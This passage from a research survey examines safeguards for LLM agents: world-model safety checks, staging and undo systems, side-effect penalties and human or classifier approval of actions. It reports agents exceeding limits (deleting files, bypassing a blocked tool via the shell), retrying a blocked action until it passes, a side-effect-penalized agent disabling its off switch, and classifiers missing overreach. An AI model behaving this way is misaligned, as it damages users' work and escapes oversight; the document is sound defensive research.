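The tests of SafePred, DreamGuard and SeerGuard mostly compared whole systems, so they say little about how much the prediction itself contributed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate the two. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts without a world model.
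- **Optional advice:** the agent can ask a world model about an action, then decide for itself what to do.
- **Required check:** the world model assesses each eligible action, and the agent has to revise any that it blocks.

Four models served as agents, and in the main tests each also served as its own world model. They worked in HarnessAudit, an environment that covers digital office work, and IS-Bench, one that simulates household tasks. The table shows the HarnessAudit results. The first number in each cell is a safety score out of 100 for respecting limits on tools, data and information flow, and the second is a task completion score.

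| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

The required check made all four agents safer at digital work, though the gain ranged from less than 3 points to more than 10. However, GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. With the required check, the agents used an average of about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as with no prediction, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

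The household results were worse. With the required check, the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. The share fell for the other three agents, most of all for GLM, from 28.3% to 21.2%.

Optional advice had little consistent effect. The agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards. But their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was only 0% to 20%, depending on the model. Qwen and GLM scored lower on safety with the advice than without it.

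When a different model, Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the predictions for Qwen, optional advice still lowered Qwen's safety score. The required check raised the score by 2.7 points with Gemini's predictions and 3.7 with DeepSeek's, compared with 8.3 with Qwen's own.

### Missed risks and longer horizons

These gains were uneven partly because the world models missed many risks. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' predictions on recorded runs. For each proposed action, the model had to judge whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The horizon went up to six actions for digital work and three for household tasks.

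Several models had high accuracy but poor recall, which is the share of risky actions that a model flags. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. A firm choosing a world model should therefore compare recall before accuracy.

For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, though for some it later recovered. Looking further ahead is harder because the predictor has to predict both the agent's next actions and the environment's responses. Simulating each intermediate step did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B looked six actions ahead under the full task rules, step-by-step simulation was more accurate than direct prediction but caught fewer risks. This gives some support to predicting long-term effects directly, as SafePred does, but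 direct predictions also became less reliable further ahead.

### Safety gains with damaged predictions

Zhao and colleagues next corrupted the predictions to test whether the agents were using their content. In one test, they replaced the world model's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in a workspace. Qwen's safety score on digital work rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

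Four of the five kinds of damage altered only the explanation, the risk score or the advice. They left the verdict to allow or block unchanged, so the check could still stop the same action. The results show that blocking can improve safety without a useful explanation, not that the content of a prediction hardly matters for safety. They also show that the agent needs the explanation to find another way to do its job. This varied between models, since unrelated text lowered both of Gemini's scores.

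Only the fifth kind of damage reversed the verdict, so the check blocked actions that the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. This is probably because most actions are safe, so the reversed check blocked most actions and left the agent few chances to break a rule. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of how much work the agent completed.

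The recorded runs also show agents treating a favourable prediction as permission. In one run, an agent queried the world model about filing a compliance report it had prepared. The predicted risk was zero, and the agent filed the report without further checks. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. Even when each action was assessed by running it in a separate copy of the environment, Qwen's safety score was only 84.7, and violations remained.

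In one simulated household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the pour and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but this time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the check let the action through. The pour failed the benchmark's safety test. Repeated attempts can get a risky action past a predictor whose risk estimates for the same action are inconsistent.

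Attackers can also deliberately mislead world models that agents use as checks, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets*.

### When causal structure helps

A world model might predict outcomes better if it represented the environment as separate variables and learned which ones affect which, as in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026). Setting one variable then changes the others only through these links. For the invoice agent, the variables might include the bank balance, the recorded payments and the unpaid orders. Deleting a payment record would change the list of unpaid orders, which would lead the nightly program to pay again.

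Madapathi tested this idea on artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables, in which the true effect of every action was known. Each action set one or two variables. A planner simulated three steps for each action, rejected those that led to an unsafe value, and did nothing if no action remained. The study compares planners by their excess violations,

(*v* − *v*₀) / (*v*₁ − *v*₀),

where *v* is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, *v*₀ is the rate with the true rules of the system, and *v*₁ is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. A score of 0 is as good as knowing the rules, and a score of 1 means that the predictions were no help.

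With 10 variables, the structured model scored 0.25 and the best unstructured model 0.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With 20 variables, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53. Structure also helped with actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. On these actions, in the smaller systems, the structured model scored 0.18 and the best alternative 0.28. The structured model had learned a separate rule for each variable, so it could combine these rules for a new pair of changes.

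The benefit disappeared when the model had to learn its own internal variables. That version scored 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, worse than the unstructured models. It treated an action on the third real variable as a change to its own third internal variable, but nothing in its training ensured that the two represented the same quantity. DreamGuard also learns an internal state, but it doesn't assume that each number in that state corresponds to something an action can set, so this result doesn't count directly against it. The result suggests that a world model for the invoice agent should use the ledger's real fields where possible.

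Madapathi now withdraws the 36-fold reduction in safety violations reported in an earlier version of the study. The original model had learned no links between variables. The test had also used unsafe values outside the range in the training data, so the competing model failed because it had not been trained on such values, not because it lacked causal structure.

The new results come from small artificial systems that suit the structured model well, and none involve language models. Even there, a model given the true links scored 0.24 on the smaller systems and 0.34 on the larger ones, because it had to learn the strength of each effect from noisy data. The planner also treated each prediction as exact. Madapathi suggests adding uncertainty estimates and safety margins. For example, if predictions of the invoice agent's balance are often wrong by $300, the check should reject a payment predicted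 to leave $2,100 in an account with a $2,000 floor.

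## Trial runs, undo and penalties for large side effects

Even a good world model can mispredict what an action will do. For many actions, a more direct method is to try the action somewhere harmless, or hold back its effects, and look at the result before making it permanent.

### Ways to see an outcome before committing to it

In a dry run, the program that receives a request reports what it would do, without doing it. Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, already offer dry runs. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that other services offer them for agents, so that users can preview an action before approving it. For example, the invoice agent's bank could report that a $4,200 transfer would go through and leave $5,800 in the account.

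The firm could also let the agent work on a copy of the ledger. Or it could stage the agent's edits, which means storing them separately from the ledger and showing the finance manager the proposed changes, such as "one name corrected, three entries removed". For payments, it could accept the agent's order at noon but send the money at five, so the manager has time to cancel.

A trial reveals only the effects it includes. A dry run of delete_record would not reveal the nightly program's second payment to the supplier. The firm could detect that payment by running the deletion on a copy of the ledger, with a copy of the nightly program connected to a pretend bank. If the copied program still held the real bank's credentials, the trial would make a real payment to the supplier. The PocketOS agent reached the live database from a test environment in much the same way.

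### GoEX and its two kinds of undo

Patil and colleagues argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it. Their 2024 design, GoEX, therefore runs the action first and lets the user undo it.

One of GoEX's two ways to reverse an action is to have a language model write an opposite action, such as deleting an entry the agent just added. GoEX records whether the reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of action. For databases and files, GoEX can also try the action and its reversal in an isolated environment beforehand. But the model writes that test too, so a single misunderstanding could affect the action, the reversal and the test.

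The second way to undo an action is to keep the old version. GoEX leaves a database transaction open until the user accepts it, or stores earlier versions of files with Git, a program that tracks changes. Both methods reliably restore the old state, but they take more storage or computing time, and an open transaction can make other users of the database wait.

For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, GoEX relies on "damage confinement", which means limiting the worst that can happen. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and gives the agent only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. This test is crude, since a request to summarise an email from the bank might well give the agent the bank's credentials. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often its reversals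 work.

### What 290 reports about agents and files show

Later evidence suggests that agents often need a way to undo their actions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Only 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and the remaining 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused damage.

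The researchers traced each report to one or more causes:

| Cause | Reports | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent's tool calls | 218 | A rule blocks the file-reading tool, but the agent reads the same file from the command line |
| The model | 168 | The agent deletes files when the user asked it to rename them |
| Review by the user | 105 | The user approves everything automatically |

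In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the user had approved actions automatically, often because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests when they come often. In 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% describe a loss the user could not fully recover. In 68% of those that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% is probably too high for mishaps in general.

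### A filesystem that stages every change

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that shows the effects of each command and makes them reversible. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changed files separately and leaves the originals alone. The agent's later commands use the changed versions.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
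3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the overall difference and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Staging doesn't protect secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses and asks the user when a command tries to open a sensitive file. The user's answer can become a rule for that file that applies to every command. This closes the loophole in the table's first row.

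To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command does hidden damage, such as a code-checking program that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the remaining three, but YoloFS held them so the user could still reject them. In one of these three tasks, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude treated as part of publishing the program.

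The test didn't measure whether users would reject them. Each project also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A large project might produce a list of thousands of changed files, and a tired user could approve it as readily as they would approve a command.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of questions Claude Code asked the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex, which has its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 questions per task and completed every task.

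### Holding back messages and payments

YoloFS stages only changes to files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to actions that affect the outside world. In its example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to the engineers. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may disclose the key.

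Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce which others, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task, then releases or cancels everything. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed these workflows around the multi-step risks that Cordon looks for, so the results don't measure what share of ordinary incidents it would prevent.

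Holding back every action would make some tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't plan a trip around a flight it hasn't reserved. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. A travel-booking agent built on Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, since it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the confirmation email until all three reservations succeed. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

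In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. Atomix depends on somebody classifying each tool correctly. If a developer marks bank transfers as reversible, Atomix will send them immediately.

The invoice agent's payments should wait in the outbox until the task ends, but a query to a supplier can't, because the agent needs the reply to finish. The firm has to check the query separately, before anyone knows what the agent will do with the reply.

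### When the world changes after the check

Delay gives people time to check an action, but circumstances can change in the meantime, as they did for Shajari's queued order. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's account number on a web page and a guardrail confirms it is correct. If the page changes before the agent submits the payment form, the money may go to a different account. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes research that found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

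Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each with at least two steps. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later act as though it hadn't changed. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Merging two tools into one worked better, cutting the average gap between reading and acting from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer ran between them.

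The paper also reports that three defences together cut the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 of 66 plans being vulnerable. It probably counts only cases that the automatic detector flagged, and the detector found just 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.

To remove the gap between the check and the action entirely, the service that carries out the action has to do the check as part of the same operation. The firm could replace its pay tool with one that marks an invoice as paid and sends the money only if nobody has already marked it. If a colleague and the agent both try to pay the same invoice, the second attempt fails.

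Staged changes need a similar check. Suppose the manager approves a script after seeing that it removes three duplicate entries from a copy of the ledger. Running the script again on the real ledger might remove a fourth entry added since the trial. Copying the edited ledger over the real one would erase the new entry. The safe course is to apply only the three approved deletions, and only if those entries haven't changed since the trial. Cordon makes this kind of check before it commits staged files, and Atomix cancels a task if information the agent relied on has gone out of date. But Atomix detects only changes made through the tools it manages, so it would miss a colleague's payment by company card.

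### Why undo often isn't enough

Deleting an email after someone has read it doesn't remove the information from their memory or from any copies they made. The firm can cancel a disclosed API key, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse what a thief has already done with it. It has no similar remedy for a disclosed bank balance. A refund can make up for a mistaken payment, but only if the recipient agrees to it, which a thief won't do. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats such remedies as weaker than prevention for payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

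Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. If an agent crashes after paying an invoice and its operators restore it from a snapshot taken before the payment, it has no memory of paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent studies of this problem. To prevent repeats, the system has to keep a separate record of completed outside actions and leave it unchanged when the agent is restored. It can also give each payment a unique number so the bank can recognise and refuse a repeat.

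An agent may also undo work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had finished a job properly and then received a false complaint about it. Many damaged the work while trying to fix it. Instructing agents to find new evidence in the files before reversing anything reduced two measures of the damage by about two thirds. A gate that blocks the next irreversible action after detecting a failure reduced them by about 74%. A supplier's mistaken complaint that a payment never arrived could lead the invoice agent to delete a correct record.

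### Penalties that need no list of harms

The reviewer of a staged change must be able to recognise a bad result, and the person writing a rule must think of the harm in advance. Researchers have also tried to make agents avoid large side effects in general. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) listed "Follow-on Analysis", which means ruling out actions based on their downstream effects, as one way to limit an agent's impact.

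Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. Nobody has told it to protect the vase. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *s* is the state after the agent's action, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how much they differ, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A small gain in speed won't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large.

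One choice of *d* is relative reachability, which measures how many possible futures the action has closed off. Let *R*(*x*; *z*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *z*, and 0 if it can't. (The full definition also allows values in between, for states that take many steps or some luck to reach.) With *N* possible states,

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × the sum over every state *z* of max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0).

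Suppose a ledger entry can be in use, archived or permanently deleted, and the baseline is to leave it in use. From there the agent can reach all three states. If the agent archives the entry, it can still restore it, so all three states stay reachable and the penalty is 0. Deleting the entry makes two of the three states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3. The formula therefore discourages deletion even though it has no term for duplicate payments.

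It handles large losses less well. If a ledger has ten entries that the agent can only keep or permanently delete, there are 1,024 possible ledgers. Deleting the first entry rules out half of them, for a penalty of 1/2. The second deletion adds 1/4 and the third 1/8, so the last few add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but somebody then has to supply the weights.

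Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, replaces states with a set of additional goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its formula. Let *Qᵢ*(*a*) be how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let *a*₀ be a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent's score for *a* is

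task reward − *λ* × (sum of |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(*a*₀)|) / (sum of *Qᵢ*(*a*₀)),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The goals needn't include the real one. The hope is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably also affects things that people care about. With two invented goals, the ledger example might look like this:

| | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
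| Prove the payment to an auditor | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Keep the ledger short | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty before multiplying by *λ* | 0 | 2/14 = 0.14 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

If tidying the ledger earns a task reward of 1 and *λ* is 1, archiving scores 0.86, deleting 0.21 and doing nothing 0, so the agent archives the entry. If *λ* is 10, archiving scores −0.43, so the agent does nothing.

### Baselines and useful change

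Both penalties depend heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in small grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people want. In one test it took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.
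- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to cancel out its own success. It earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, both problems disappear. But the comparison then has to look ahead, or it will miss delayed effects such as putting a vase on the belt.

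Even the last baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

The penalties can also discourage useful change. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so a shorter ledger increased the penalty in the example. Penalizing only losses would avoid this, but in one test with the second baseline, agents penalized this way disabled their off switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not. A more basic problem for the invoice agent is that paying a bill is irreversible and reduces what the firm can do with its money, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a bad deletion might also stop the agent from paying.

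### A later test with language models

The 2018 experiments are mainly of historical interest, because the exact reachability formula compares all pairs of states and is impractical beyond grid worlds. Overman and Bayati adapted the idea to language models. They replace the additional goals with scores from several weaker models that review each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action.

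They also adjust *λ* automatically. After each action, the system learns whether the action did harm and sets

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*loss* − *α*),

where *loss* is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, *α* is the rate of harm that the principal accepts, and *η* is the size of each adjustment. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore balances 19 harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate near 5%.

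In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real programming problems, using different amounts of effort. The researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough solutions. The scores came from ten reviews by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the least thorough solution was the baseline.

| How the system chose a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
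|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |

The penalty met its target but lost most of the benefit of the better solutions. The loss was smaller in a text-based adventure game, where a 10% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0.

This version only partly meets the original aim, because someone has to define harm and the system has to find out after each action whether it occurred. It also becomes less strict after every safe action until it allows another harmful one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

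### Choosing at random from the better actions

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will take a harmful one if the score overrates it enough to rank it first. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the agent choose at random from the better actions. The agent starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the payments a careful clerk might make and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how useful they seem, keeps the best fraction *q*, and draws one in proportion to its original probability.

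Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution. Keeping only a fraction *q* raises the probability of each remaining action to at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × the sum of *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*) over all actions.

The sum is the expected cost of the base distribution. If it is 0.001 and *q* is 0.1, the agent's expected cost is at most 0.01. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and one is a disaster with a cost of 1. The agent picks at random from the best 100, so if the disaster is among them, the agent chooses it with probability 1/100. If the disaster ranked first, an agent that always took the top-ranked action would choose it every time.

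A smaller *q* gives better actions but a weaker guarantee, and at *q* = 0.001 the bound in this example is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound also covers only a single choice, so the risk builds up if the agent chooses repeatedly.

The weak point is the assumption that the base distribution is safe. The firm needs a great many past payments to observe a cost of 0.001 directly, and the figure has to hold in the agent's present circumstances. A clerk's record from a time when few fraudulent invoices arrived is a poor guide to a month when a thief sends hundreds. If the base cost that month is 0.05, the bound with *q* = 0.1 rises from 1% to 50%.

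## Approval by a person or a second model

Several of the guards described so far require a person's approval. Progent, for example, requires it for wider policies, and YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate until the user commits them. Some systems instead use a second language model to allow or block each action. Either kind of reviewer is a weak check without enough information to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

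### What a reviewer needs to know

Suppose the finance manager gets the request "Allow pay("Oakley Timber", 4200)?" To answer it sensibly, she needs to know

- the payment's effect, including which invoice it settles, which account receives the money and whether the firm has already paid;
- its reach, such as whether it leaves enough in the account for the rent;
- whether she can still cancel it later, and until when.

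The request contains only a name and an amount, so it would look the same if a thief had changed the supplier's stored account number.

Operating system commands can reveal even less. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines whether "clean" deletes only the build files or the source code and its history. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in their incident reports. Yet most approval requests in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

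Wu and colleagues measured how much it helps a reviewer to see a command's effects. They wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The reviewer was a language model, which in some runs also received a report from their system, Caper. Caper first runs the command in an isolated container and lists the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the container.

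| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by treating nearly every command as suspect. Predictions did not help it recognise the harmless ones.

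A report of effects still needs interpretation. In one task, a command deleted three database tables, but the report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper can't undo anything that happens outside its container, so it switches off network access. Without network access, it couldn't try out a payment, and the firm would need something like a dry run from its bank. Wu and colleagues didn't test malicious programs that detect the container or delay their harm.

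### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic page, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But there are other signs of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only 3 said they read them carefully.

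Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

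The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have gone through.

Anthropic developed the classifier and designed this comparison, which favours the classifier in some ways. The testers had no code of their own at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is weak evidence about actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, and the decline over a session fits what users report about themselves.

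Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own setting, possibly to suit the task.

### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic calls automatic approval "auto mode". In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan in later versions. It handles a proposed action as follows:

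1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do any that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
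5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. However, the classifier may lack information about what an action affects. For the invoice agent, such a classifier would receive the manager's instruction and the payment call, but not the ledger entry showing that the firm had already paid. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

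Adding the second stage blocks fewer harmless actions but lets through more that should be blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far in trying to help, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were so few of these actions, a 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%.

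In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) might not mean to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and it repeated that advice when it made auto mode the default.

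### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that are vague about which things the agent may change. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches of code. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains jobs with very similar names that the agent must leave alone.

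The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the benchmark allowed, and auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%). This rate is far above Anthropic's 17%, for several reasons.

Part of the difference comes from actions that the classifier never received. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. Auto mode treats this as an ordinary edit inside the project, so 51 forbidden changes went ahead without review. Of the actions it received, the classifier missed 64 of 91 forbidden ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

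The tests also used different kinds of cases. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real work, where an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly. Neither figure gives the miss rate for an ordinary user.

In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The three classifiers missed between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. The study found a deeper reason for this, which was that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, the benchmark might allow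 the agent to delete only files belonging to one person and one part of the project, although the user had mentioned neither limit.

The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions missed, original request | With the rules added | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
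| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

More capable models didn't achieve this. With a stronger model, Codex's classifier missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions instead of 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block. The classifiers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's usual classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

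Many of the misses in AmPermBench are therefore failures to guess an unwritten rule. A user who reads the approval request carefully can do better because she knows what she meant, but only if the request shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

A reviewer applying written rules still needs accurate information about the target. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate test with several models, reviewers that knew the rules but not the results of earlier tool calls missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they had those results. Hiding tool results from Anthropic's classifier protects the classifier against injected instructions but also removes this evidence.

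A classifier sometimes wrongly approved an action even when it had identified that the user hadn't authorised it. In one run with the rules added, Codex's classifier rated 30 actions as low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A firm that wants to block every action identified as unauthorised has to make that a fixed rule.

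Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user's rules would not always be.

### What happens when people set the rules

Yan's user study compared people who set standing rules for four categories of action with people who approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a third group, a language model had sorted the actions in advance into those that could run and those that needed the user's approval.

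| Design | People | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Review by a model, then by the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

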